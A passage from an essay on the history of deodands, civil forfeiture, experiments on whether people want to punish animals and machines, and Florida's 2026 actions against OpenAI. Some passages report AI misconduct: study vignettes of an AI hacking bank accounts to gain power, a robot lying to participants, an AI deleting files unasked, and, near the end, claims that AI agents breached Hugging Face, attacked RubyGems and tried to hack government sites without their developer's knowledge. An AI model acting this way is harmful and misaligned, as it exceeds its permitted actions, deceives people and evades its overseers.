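In a speech in February 1845, Campbell complained that the doctrine was ridiculous and, worse, that juries had stopped following it. The law required a deodand when the owner was blameless and forbade one when the owner was negligent, but juries did the opposite. He called this a "laudable and natural feeling", but said that jurors in the "inflamed state" produced by sitting over a dead body were unfit to punish anybody, and the company was not even on trial before them.

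Yet Campbell told the Lords that, for the sake of public safety, he would keep deodands unless Parliament gave victims' families a right to sue. He admitted that the deodand might make coach owners and railway directors more careful, and there was nothing else to frighten them. At common law, a man who broke his leg through a coach owner's negligence could sue, but if he died, his family could not. A husband whose wife died in such an accident could not even recover the cost of her funeral. Campbell knew the rule well because, as a barrister in 1808, he had reported the case usually cited for it, *Baker v. Bolton*. Lord Lyttelton had already introduced a bill to let families sue, and Campbell wanted it to go forward together with the abolition of deodands.

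Both bills failed in 1845, and Campbell brought them back the next year. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in April 1846 that he had heard of opposition from railway interests in the Commons, where a single company could supposedly muster eighty votes. Lord Brougham attacked the usual justification for *Baker v. Bolton*, that human life is too precious to price. He said that judges awarded nothing for a life because they could not award an infinite sum.

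In May, Denman called the deodand a remnant of a barbarous and absurd law, but also the "only security now against death being caused by reckless conduct". He therefore considered its abolition a strong argument for the compensation bill. But his own court had kept quashing deodands, so there was little security to lose. In the same debate, Campbell imagined Lord Lyndhurst in a railway accident and said the company would be extremely sorry if he broke a limb, because he could sue, but would not care a farthing if he died.

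Members of the Commons raised further objections. Sir James Graham pointed out that a colliery explosion, almost always caused by the carelessness of some poorly paid worker, might kill ninety men, and the owners could then face ninety lawsuits. Viscount Sandon feared that a widow would remarry and that the money would go on a "drunken frolic". The Attorney General, Sir John Jervis, objected that if an artisan and a gentleman with £10,000 a year died in the same crash, the company would owe their families very different sums for a single act.

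In the last debate, on 11 August, James Stuart-Wortley argued for delay and asked for a committee to examine the whole subject. He did not defend the doctrine, but he said that the deodand was the only "cheap and ready compensation" the poor had. He said a family that had to go to court would face expense and risk, and might end up with a judgment against a railway servant who was "a man of straw". Hansard's *House Of Commons* gives the main speeches without the speakers' names, which come from Kirton-Darling.

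Jervis had said in July that it was very desirable for deodands to compensate families, but he now argued that this would not work. The amount of a deodand depended on the value of the object that caused the death, which had nothing to do with the family's loss. Someone would have to set the right amount, and he did not trust "the defective machinery of a coroner's court" to do it. Another problem was that the town corporations and lords of manors who owned the right to collect deodands would demand compensation if Parliament redirected the money to families. They would have no claim if it abolished deodands altogether. Earlier in the debate, another member had said he believed that Liverpool's corporation received a considerable sum from deodands.

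Wakley thought the deodand was useless against negligent companies, though he had as much reason as anyone to want a way to punish them. He objected that it spared some guilty people and penalised some innocent ones. A stable keeper who lent an unmanageable horse to a wild, drunken apprentice would escape, while a gentleman would be liable if his servant was riding. A jury could penalise a railway company when a wheel came off, even if the company had inspected every wheel before departure. Wakley voted with the government, and the House rejected Wortley's proposed committee by 51 votes to 6.

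The Queen assented to the abolition Act on 18 August. The Act, reproduced in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended the forfeiture of any chattel that had "moved to or caused the death of man". It also removed the absurd requirement that every murder indictment state the weapon's value or say that it had none. The compensation measure, the Fatal Accidents Act, came into effect eight days after the royal assent. Campbell called it the most important measure since the repeal of the Corn Laws.

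### Why Parliament acted when it did

Historians and lawyers have offered four explanations for abolition: the doctrine was absurd, the railways lobbied against it, the authorities distrusted popular juries, and compensation for families had made the deodand unnecessary.

The doctrine's absurdity helps to explain why abolition met so little resistance, but not why it happened when it did. Hardly anyone in either House defended the doctrine, but it had been absurd for a long time. By Campbell's account, the money had originally paid for masses to speed the dead person's soul through purgatory, which England's Protestant rulers had stopped believing in three centuries before abolition. Shipowners had been objecting since 1377. Parliament could also have reformed the deodand instead of abolishing it. In 1841, a writer in the *Monthly Law Magazine* proposed letting inquest juries set aside part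 of each deodand for the bereaved, which would have given the old custom a purpose that Victorians could respect.

Railway lobbying fits the date much better. Butler says that railway interests largely pushed the Act through, citing the historian Elisabeth Cawthon, who describes employers, lawyers and judges getting "in the ear of Parliament". But the Queen's Bench was already protecting the companies from most large deodands, and abolition came with a new liability that could cost them more. Campbell also expected railway members to vote against his bills. EncycloReader makes the more modest claim that the end of deodands partly reduced the railways' hostility to the compensation bill. On that reading, abolition was a concession to the companies in exchange for a bill they disliked. The small vote on 11 August, with no sign of the eighty railway members, is at least consistent with this.

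Kirton-Darling attributes abolition mainly to distrust of juries. He argues that Parliament could have tolerated an object that caused a death, but not a group of neighbours free to decide what it was worth. Campbell's remark about inflamed jurors and Jervis's about the coroner's court both support him. Yet both men wanted juries to set the damages under the new Act. Jervis said he had "great reliance upon the judgment of an English jury", and thought the courts promptly corrected any that went too far. Campbell hoped juries would award enough to teach careless railway companies "a proper lesson".

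At a civil trial, the company was a party with its own witnesses, a judge directed the jurors on the law, and the verdict came months after the funeral. An inquest often took place in a pub near the scene, with the body on view. Kirton-Darling quotes two historians who call the inquest the only court where working-class people could serve as jurors. The politicians may have had a fair objection to punishing a company without a trial, and may also have preferred jurors who owned property. The two motives can't be told apart in their speeches.

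Campbell and Denman both said that the new right to sue for compensation should replace deodands as the way to make companies careful. This explains why Parliament passed the two Acts together, but not why anyone wanted to abolish deodands, since Parliament could have kept them and also let families sue.

The explanations are therefore strongest together. Railway deaths turned a minor nuisance into a serious expense, judges refused to let inquest juries use the deodand as a fine, and Campbell's other bill gave Parliament a replacement. Abolition did not require persuading anyone that a locomotive was innocent. Holmes's story of vengeance slowly giving way to payment leaves out this last stage, when owners were already paying and people were arguing over who could make them pay, and how much.

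### What families received

Some families benefited from deodands, although Campbell told the Lords that relatives got nothing under the old law, however gross the negligence. He was right that they had no legal entitlement. In London in 1825 the authorities granted one widow a £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run over her husband. Another received a £10 deodand on a cask of ginger that her husband had been carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1833 a jury seems to have made a shipowner support John Skinner's widow by threatening to impose a deodand.

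The help could take odd forms. Robert Cocking, a stuntman at Vauxhall Gardens, died in 1837 when his parachute failed. The jury declared the parachute deodand, and the Treasury agreed to give it to a fund for his widow, but she never collected it. It eventually went to auction, where the owner of the gardens probably bought it.

Whether a bereaved family received any of the deodand money depended on the jury, the coroner, the Queen's Bench and whoever held the right to the money. The Fatal Accidents Act replaced this discretion with a legal claim. A family could now sue over a death if the dead person could have sued had they survived, and the jury would divide the damages among the family members.

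Kirton-Darling finds that the claim was hard to use in practice. The dead person's estate had to bring the action, and many families were too poor to go through probate, the legal process for settling an estate. They also had to prove negligence. Judges read the Act as covering only financial loss, so families could recover nothing for grief, and those with informal earnings had trouble proving what they had lost. Only relatives listed in the Act qualified. Workers' families did worst, because courts held that a man who signed an employment contract had accepted the risks of the job, which ruled out claims for many deaths in mines and on the railways. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that however gross the neglect, "all interests are arrayed against the survivors".

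Cawthon judges that courts compensated bereaved families "rarely and begrudgingly". Passengers' families were more successful, and railway companies soon complained that juries awarded too much. Kirton-Darling calls Wortley's warning about men of straw prescient, which seems right for workers but less so for passengers, whose families did win money from companies. No one appears to have counted how many families received something before and after 1846, so it is impossible to say whether the bereaved as a whole were better off.

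The loss of public condemnation is clearer. The Sonning jurors could blame the Great Western and impose a large penalty. After 1846, an inquest jury that found a death accidental could not impose a penalty. Campbell had promised that damages would teach the railway companies a lesson, but judges told the civil juries that might later hear these cases to only calculate the loss and not to use damages as punishment. Kirton-Darling sees a distant successor to the deodand in the reports that coroners now write on how to prevent future deaths. In these reports the coroner, without the jury, condemns a system or a procedure instead of an object such as a cart.

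### Guilty property in American law

In the United States, the government can still sue a car, a house or cash that it connects with a crime. This is called civil forfeiture, and the government can win without convicting the owner. The property's name often appears in the title of the case. In 1974, the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico keep a yacht on which police had found marijuana, even though the leasing company that owned it knew nothing about the drugs. Congress has since given innocent owners a defence in most federal cases.

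The deodand obviously resembles this practice, and American lawyers often cite it as an ancestor, but the descent is doubtful. Tennessee's highest court said in 1916 that deodands never became part of American common law because Americans found them so repugnant, and the Supreme Court repeated the point in the yacht case. The usual alternative is the English customs and shipping statutes that let officials seize smuggled goods and the ships that carried them.

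Hockstad says the Tennessee court was wrong, citing the Supreme Court's 1844 decision in *United States v. Cargo of the Brig Malek Adhel*. The Court condemned an armed ship whose captain had attacked other vessels. Although the ship's owners were innocent, the Court treated the ship itself as the offender, much as Chief Justice Marshall had. This shows that American judges were willing to blame a ship. But the Court was applying an Act of Congress against piracy, whereas a deodand followed a death, usually an accidental one. The case is therefore weak evidence that Americans ever adopted deodands.

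The constitutions of New Hampshire and Vermont prohibit deodands, so their drafters knew of the custom and did not want it, but this does not establish whether any American jury had ever imposed one.

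## What experiments show about punishing animals and machines

Psychologists have tested whether people today still want to punish animals that kill, and whether they feel the same about machines.

### Sharks, bulls and dogs

Goodwin and Benforado (2015), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, asked people about animals that had attacked someone. As far as they knew, theirs was the first such experiment. They chose animals because it is hard to tell why people punish humans. Someone who wants a longer sentence for murder than for theft may think that murderers deserve it, or that society has more reason to discourage murder. Carlsmith and Darley, whose work Danaher relies on, had treated attention to the severity of a crime as a sign of retribution. Goodwin and Benforado asked 121 Americans how much severity should matter if the aim is retribution, and how much if it is deterrence. The answers averaged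 4.43 and 4.46 out of 5, so a person who punishes serious crimes heavily could have either aim.

In a pilot study, 204 people on average strongly disagreed that catching and killing a shark that had attacked a human would deter other sharks. Their mean rating was 1.46 on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9. Killing the shark also gives it no chance to behave better. That leaves retribution and incapacitation as the only likely motives, and the experiments tried to separate them.

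In one experiment, researchers gave 253 Americans descriptions of attacks by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and a man who set off a bomb in a subway station. Each attack either damaged property or killed a German shepherd, a 53-year-old homeless man or a ten-year-old girl. The greater the loss, the more participants favoured putting the attacker to death and the more they thought it deserved to die.

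Incapacitation does not explain this victim-identity effect well. An animal that can kill a grown man is at least as dangerous as one that can kill a little girl. The effect also remained after the researchers adjusted for how dangerous participants thought each attacker was. On a correlation scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), it was 0.33 for the bull, 0.22 for the human, 0.18 for the shark and 0.16 for the pit bull. These effects are modest, but the one for the human falls within the range for the animals.

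Another experiment varied the culprit. A white pointer shark killed either a girl called Melissa or a Rottweiler called Rocky, and the authorities then killed a shark. In one version they got the right one. In the other they killed a very similar shark that had not carried out the attack. On a nine-point scale, 153 students rated how much the dead shark had deserved to die:

| | Shark that made the attack | Similar shark that did not |
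|---|---|---|
| Victim was Melissa | 4.14 | 1.82 |
| Victim was Rocky | 3.14 | 1.57 |

Goodwin and Benforado call the difference between the columns the targeted-punishment effect. A person who only wanted fewer dangerous sharks would have little reason to care which one died. The judge at Savigny made a similar distinction when he hanged the sow and spared her piglets.

But every student rated both sharks, and comparing them may have led students to treat them differently. A follow-up with 407 people avoided this problem by telling each person about only one shark. It also came close to ruling out incapacitation as a motive, because the authorities were going to kill the shark anyway. Participants said how painful its death should be and how much of a scarce anaesthetic it deserved. Acceptance of pain averaged 2.75 out of 9 for the guilty shark and 1.74 for the innocent one. In a last experiment,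 500 people accepted more pain for a shark that had killed Melissa (2.89) than for one that had killed a man who had secretly abused children (2.08).

In both of these experiments, participants' ratings of revenge, amends and blame statistically accounted for the difference, but their ratings of danger did not. This statistical link is weaker evidence than the difference itself, because someone who wants a shark to die painfully will probably also say that revenge is important, whichever thought came first.

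All these averages are below the middle of the scale. Even the shark that killed Melissa scored only 4.14, so the typical student leaned against saying that it deserved to die. Goodwin and Benforado concede this and describe the feeling as "fairly widespread, but possibly low-level, and probably implicit". A few participants were much more punitive. The animal trials could therefore end without the wish to punish animals disappearing, but that wish is now mild among people with no connection to the victim.

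It is unclear how the targeted-punishment effect would apply to software. A copy of a model that approved a fatal prescription is identical to the thousands of copies that did not, whereas any two sharks differ. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. If they punish in the same way, they may want action against systems that had no part in the harm, though thinking worse of AI in general is very different from wanting to punish it.

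### Asking people whether to punish a machine

Many researchers have measured whether people blame machines, but very few have asked about punishment. Ungless and colleagues point out that some studies don't separate the two. Waytz and colleagues described an accident with a self-driving car, then asked whether the engineer should be punished, the company punished financially and the car destroyed. They counted the answers as part of a blame score.

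Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, ran the largest early study that kept them separate. They recruited 3,315 Americans online and gave each a short story about a harm in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either alone or under human supervision. Participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans on a scale from 0 to 3. They wanted slightly more punishment for a machine that acted alone, and made little distinction between robots and programs. A replication with 244 people, chosen to match the population, supported the findings.

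Participants' answers differed greatly around the average of 1.42. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.28 for machines. It would have been 1.5 if half the participants had chosen 0 and half had chosen 3, which means that many must have wanted either no punishment or a great deal of it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly finds that people disagree about whether to blame AI systems at all, and that their general stance largely determines how they judge a particular case.

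Lima and colleagues also asked what punishing a machine would achieve. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants doubted that punishment would serve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96).

Participants wanted more punishment for machines if they thought it would deter the machine or serve retribution. Those who thought punishment would reform the machine, much as developers retrain a faulty model, wanted no more of it than those who did not. This suggests that some participants had retribution in mind, even though most said it would not work.

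The comparison with humans is flawed because participants who read about a machine answered the questions about purposes and assets before they said how much to punish it, while those who read about a human started with the story. Thinking about whether a machine can own anything might have made punishment seem sillier, which would mean 1.42 is too low.

Participants thought that the machine and others involved, such as its manufacturer and supervisor, were responsible and deserved punishment. When the machine acted alone, they blamed its supervisor less and the others more. Neither the prediction that people will want the AI itself punished nor the rival prediction fits these results well, because participants wanted to punish both the machine and the people behind it.

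Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment that, unlike a survey, tested whether people would give up money to punish a machine. Ferdig and Mishra had participants share money with a computer program, which then deceived them and gave them an unfair share. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less, though they recognised afterwards that money means nothing to a computer. Their impulse to punish was apparently stronger than their belief that punishment would accomplish anything.

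They may also have found it unsatisfying. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people punish machines for wrongdoing but tend to feel less sense of justice than when they punish humans, although not every experiment showed this. One explanation they tested is that punishment is a way of communicating with the offender.

Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer found in *Get the Message* that victims' satisfaction with punishing a human offender depends on how the offender responds. Molnar, in a working paper on revenge, reports very little evidence that people simply want wrongdoers to suffer. People who would otherwise punish harshly chose a milder punishment if they could tell the wrongdoer the reason for it. Nobody can explain a punishment to a shark, which may be one reason the ratings for sharks were so low. Mulligan saw a similar difficulty with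 punishing robots.

### Meeting the robot

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot tell participants that, while inspecting a mine railway, it had seen a runaway train with four miners on board. The robot said it could have switched the train to a side track, where the train would have killed one man, but it did nothing and the four died. It told half the participants this flatly, while for the others it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers showed videos of the robot to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people online, and another 106 people in the Netherlands met it in a laboratory.

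Lee and colleagues conclude that participants in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish the robot, while those online were willing to punish it but not to blame it. If this is right, surveys like the one by Lima and colleagues may overstate how willing people would be to punish a machine in front of them.

The evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. In the laboratory, the researchers found no relationship between believing the robot could think or feel and assigning it more blame or punishment, but people can want to punish a robot for other reasons. The paper does not report the average blame or punishment in the laboratory, but it does report that participants whose anger and disgust rose more during the session assigned more of both. Not everyone, therefore, can have given the robot the lowest rating.

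The online averages also contradict the paper's title. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave the robot 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment over the deaths, and Dutch participants gave it 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups leaned towards leniency, and both gave higher ratings for blame than for punishment.

According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, most college students in an earlier experiment did hold a robot they met in person morally accountable, though less than they would a human and more than a vending machine. The robot, called Robovie, lied to them about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt, and many became visibly upset and argued with it. The students were also defending their own score, while the people in Lee's laboratory heard about fictional miners. Having a personal grievance may matter more than being in the same room as the robot.

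People who feel wronged by an algorithm may retaliate against other machines. In *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, participants who had experienced discrimination by an algorithm were more willing to behave unethically towards AI agents and expected to feel less guilty about it, a pattern the paper calls "tit for tat". This is less convincing evidence of a wish to punish than people giving up money to make a computer lose some, because people often gain from cheating a shop's software.

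### When a human shares the blame

In most real cases, people can blame a user or a company as well as the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what each had done. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses and was better able to foresee them.

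The later experiments, with about 160 people in each, show how much this result depended on the story:

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both to seek money, as a route to power, and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The user told the AI to hack, and it did | 47 | 87 |
| The AI told a human to hack, and the human did | 57 | 87 |
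| The AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack | 25 | 94 |

When the human intended the crime, participants blamed the human far more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. The AI drew more blame only when the user had asked for something innocent. Even then, a human who made the same choice drew more blame than the AI, scoring 94. Giving the AI its own ambitions made no difference, so participants seem to have cared about who chose the crime, not how independent the machine was in general.

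None of these stories included a company. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants thought the developer had caused the losses about as much as the AI had. They blamed the user less than before, but their view of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about the same whether it had never looked for the danger or had found it and released the system anyway to beat its competitors.

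Carro and Lagnado's study is the closest anyone has come to testing Mulligan's claim about the apparent cause of suffering. If she is right, people should keep blaming the AI after they learn that a company was at fault, and they did. But the study measured blame, not a wish to punish, and the developer in its story had not faced any penalty. People might have been satisfied if the developer had been convicted, not just described as negligent.

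They also split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool scored 79 for blame and the model 70, while the user's score fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give everyone a high score, but they blamed the user less when the story named more machines. A company could exploit this by describing its product as a chain of separate agents, although in this experiment the user benefited.

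Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), however, report in *Who's to Blame* that the more participants blamed either a human or a machine, the less they blamed the other. Participants put more blame on whichever one broke a norm, human or machine. Studies of cars have produced conflicting results. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more.

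How researchers ask the question may explain some of the conflict. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a researcher described real incidents, such as software that put racist labels on photographs, and sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who thought the AI's mind was more like a human's blamed it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less to the company. Courts often require this kind of division, so a company could gain from giving its chatbot a personality.

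### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot take it

A judge can't order an AI system to pay damages, so a juror who blames one has to put that share of the fault somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens to it. In a paper from November 2026, they report an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories:

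- criminals clone a woman's voice from her videos and use it to fake a kidnapping;
- a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI;
- an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI, which leaks it;
- an AI deletes business files whose owner had ignored advice to make backups.

The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check, 69 (36%, the study's headline figure) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 25% of all verdicts, counting one verdict per juror per story.

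Nguyen and colleagues listed the AI as a possible culprit and asked about it directly, so these figures do not show how many people would think of blaming it unprompted. Some jurors assigned it very little blame. One thought it had "some latitude" and assigned it 12%, while another assigned it 65% for deleting files without asking anyone.

Jurors blamed the AI most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of verdicts) and the deleted files (37%), and much less often for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%). The company that deployed the AI had helped cause the harm in the first two stories but not in the others, so the company's innocence does not explain why jurors blamed the AI. However, the stories also differ in other ways. In the kidnapping story, for example, the criminal is an obvious person to blame.

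How much jurors blamed the AI had little relation to whether they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. This seems to conflict with the finding about names and hobbies. The explanation may be that a humanlike description affects how people see one particular AI, whatever they think of AI in general.

Next, the researchers told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The researchers call it blame leakage when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured leakage against two standards for what a verdict without it would look like.

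Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second verdicts illustrate the two standards.

| Juror's second verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | By the absolute standard only |
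| Moved extra blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | By both standards |

Under the absolute standard, the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, as an employer answers for an employee. By this standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). Under the proportional standard, removing the AI is no reason to change the remaining parties' blame relative to one another. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

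The higher figure is partly a result of arithmetic. A juror who removes the AI and scales up the other shares will leak blame by the absolute standard whenever the victim or the user was already at fault, even though the juror has not turned against the victim. The lower figure is therefore better evidence that people actively shift blame, though the higher one is more useful to someone who thinks deployers should always answer for their systems.

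Both percentages leave out jurors who never blamed the AI. As shares of all 389 verdicts the researchers analysed, the figures are about 18% and 7%. Some people may also have changed their minds just because they were answering a second time, but nobody can say how many without a comparison group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

Even a few points of blame leaking to a victim can reduce the victim's damages. If the author of the manuscript had lost $100,000 and was 10% at fault, a court that reduces damages in proportion to fault would award $90,000. At 25%, it would award $75,000. Under the strictest American rule, a victim who is at all at fault receives nothing, so any leakage to a previously blameless victim would end the claim.

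Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any careless deployer or user. This would help when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 verdicts where blame moved only to the victim. It might also tempt jurors to invent some fault for a rich company. To test this, the researchers explained several such rules to jurors and showed them what each verdict would cost. Only 10 of 258 verdicts then crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who were not told the rules.

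### Blame, punishment and political demand

People can hold someone more responsible without punishing them more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants spend money to punish real people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. Participants held selfish people more responsible when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human, but punished both groups equally. They could not punish the AI itself. But if blame and punishment can differ for humans, how much people blame a machine is a poor guide to how much they want it punished.

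Unfair treatment by a machine may even make people less inclined to punish anyone. In a study by Zhang (2024), participants received an unfair share from either an AI or a human, then played a second game in which they could give up some of their own money to punish an unfair player. About 12% did so after dealing with the AI, against 19% after dealing with the human. Zhang attributes the difference to people blaming an unfair AI less than an unfair human. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* notes that research of this kind lacks a comparison group that dealt with a fair AI. Contact with any machine, fair or unfair, might have had the same effect.

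Most participants in these studies were American, with some from Britain and the Netherlands. In a 2021 paper that *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported parallel patterns of blame for robots in the United States and Japan. The Dutch people who watched Lee's robot online were slightly more lenient than the Americans, but the researchers had recruited the two groups through different websites. This evidence is too limited to show whether the wish to punish machines varies with a country's law, religion or experience of AI.

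There are also few studies based on real incidents. Besides the study with the photograph labels, Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read summaries of AI failures from the news. When the failure involved a moral violation, participants thought worse of the AI but no worse of its makers or users. However, these failures had happened to other people, not to the participants.

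Experimenters also decide facts that people would dispute after a real death. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI had chosen to hack the banks. A bereaved family would hear the company blame the user, and might later read internal emails showing that engineers had warned of the danger. The family would have months to think, and a lawyer to tell them whom they could sue. They would be far angrier than a volunteer, but much of what they learned would lead them to direct that anger at people.

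Political demand requires still more, because someone has to organise a campaign, write to a legislator or change their vote, and ask for something specific. A person could give an AI 80 out of 100 for blame and then ask only for the company to pay. In the experiments, a substantial minority blamed an AI when asked and some wanted it punished, which makes it hard to maintain that people will see AI systems as mere tools. But the results give little reason to expect that people will want to punish the AI instead of acting against the company. Researchers could test this more directly by making participants choose, for example between deleting the model and prosecuting its developer, and by charging them for either choice.

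## What has been demanded after harms involving AI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two men who worked on the campus and wounded several other people. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is awaiting trial for murder. Prosecutors read his conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and found that the exchanges had continued until minutes before the attack. They could not charge the chatbot, so Florida's attorney general had to decide whether to pursue OpenAI.

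In cases like this one, the person or thing people blame is often not the one sanctioned. People may also want some combination of deserved punishment, greater safety, and compensation for the injured.

### Florida and ChatGPT

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the prosecutors' findings in April 2026. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's news release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He was relying on a Florida law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it, but he opened the investigation into OpenAI rather than ChatGPT.

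Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of such a case. A human adviser would normally be guilty of murder only if he meant to help the killer. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), Ikner asked the chatbot when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. A porter might innocently answer the first question, but not after hearing the other two. Anyone who calls the chatbot a murderer has to believe that it understood the questions together and meant to help the killer.

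OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the crime. Its spokesperson quoted in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* said the chatbot had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged violence. The company said it had contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

OpenAI is hard to prosecute for a different reason. No employee was talking to Ikner, so there is no obvious guilty mind to attribute to the company, and prosecutors have to find people there who knew of the danger and ignored it. Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and admitted that he did not know whether the company was criminally liable. His subpoenas asked for the company's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts from three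 dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that might make this search unnecessary. It would allow prosecutors to seek criminal penalties against companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). These could include any company with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Uthmeier said "a chatbot cannot be charged," but he thought the company that designed it and collected the subscription fees could be.

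His office did not say what prosecutors would have to prove about the company's knowledge or intentions. If the AI's part in the crime were enough, the software would take the place of the guilty employee, and a company could be convicted even if nobody there had done anything wrong. If the law required proof that managers knew of the danger, it might add little to prosecutors' existing powers.

The proposed penalties have different aims. Payments would compensate victims, and a court-appointed monitor would mainly protect safety. Fines could express condemnation or make other companies more careful. The state might also suspend a company's business after a conviction, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). A suspension would keep a dangerous chatbot away from Floridians, but it could also cut them off from the company's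 harmless products.

Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", and said his office was looking at what executives had known. He also treated the chatbot as an active participant, saying that AI "picks the hour, chooses the place". WFTV's headline, *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*, made the chatbots sound like the defendants, though according to the article the penalties would fall on corporations.

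Uthmeier also wanted the state's Board of Medicine to look into chatbots for practising medicine without a licence, because some people had followed their advice and become ill. This came closer to treating the chatbot as a person, since licensing rules normally apply to individuals who give advice. But a chatbot has no career to lose, so any order would have to require a company to change or withdraw it.

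Melissa Sims, a nurse consultant who spoke at the September announcement, said that police had arrested her because of a screenshot of a fake text message, and that nobody had checked the original. It took her months to clear her name. She asked for "accountability from the start", from the investigation to the courtroom. She seems to have wanted investigators to check their evidence, and punishing the software or its maker would not meet that demand.

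### The civil suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that they misled people about ChatGPT's safety and released it carelessly. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly pushed out a version called ChatGPT-4o without enough safety review.

The complaint asks for damages, including punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim's loss. It also asks for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and for orders to stop the alleged deception and protect children's data. It does not ask the court to order the deletion of any model.

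Uthmeier had said that AI is not "a silent tool", but his lawyers describe ChatGPT as a defective product. That description helps them because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without intending any harm. OpenAI's spokesperson called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool", but the company's lawyers deny that it is a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. They argued this when they asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the university shooting. They also argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

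A widow is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, though she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. She disputes another of OpenAI's defences, that the constitutional right to free speech protects it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her lawsuit does not show what she would do to ChatGPT if she could, since no court lets her sue it.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It wanted to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents that the motion cites, most of which did not involve a human criminal using the AI. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had breached the AI company Hugging Face, attacked the coding service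 RubyGems and tried to hack US government websites. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) adds that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

These incidents are closer to the retribution gap than the shooting is, because it is harder to find a person who intended the harm. The state still sought an order against the company, mainly for safety. It noted in its motion that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

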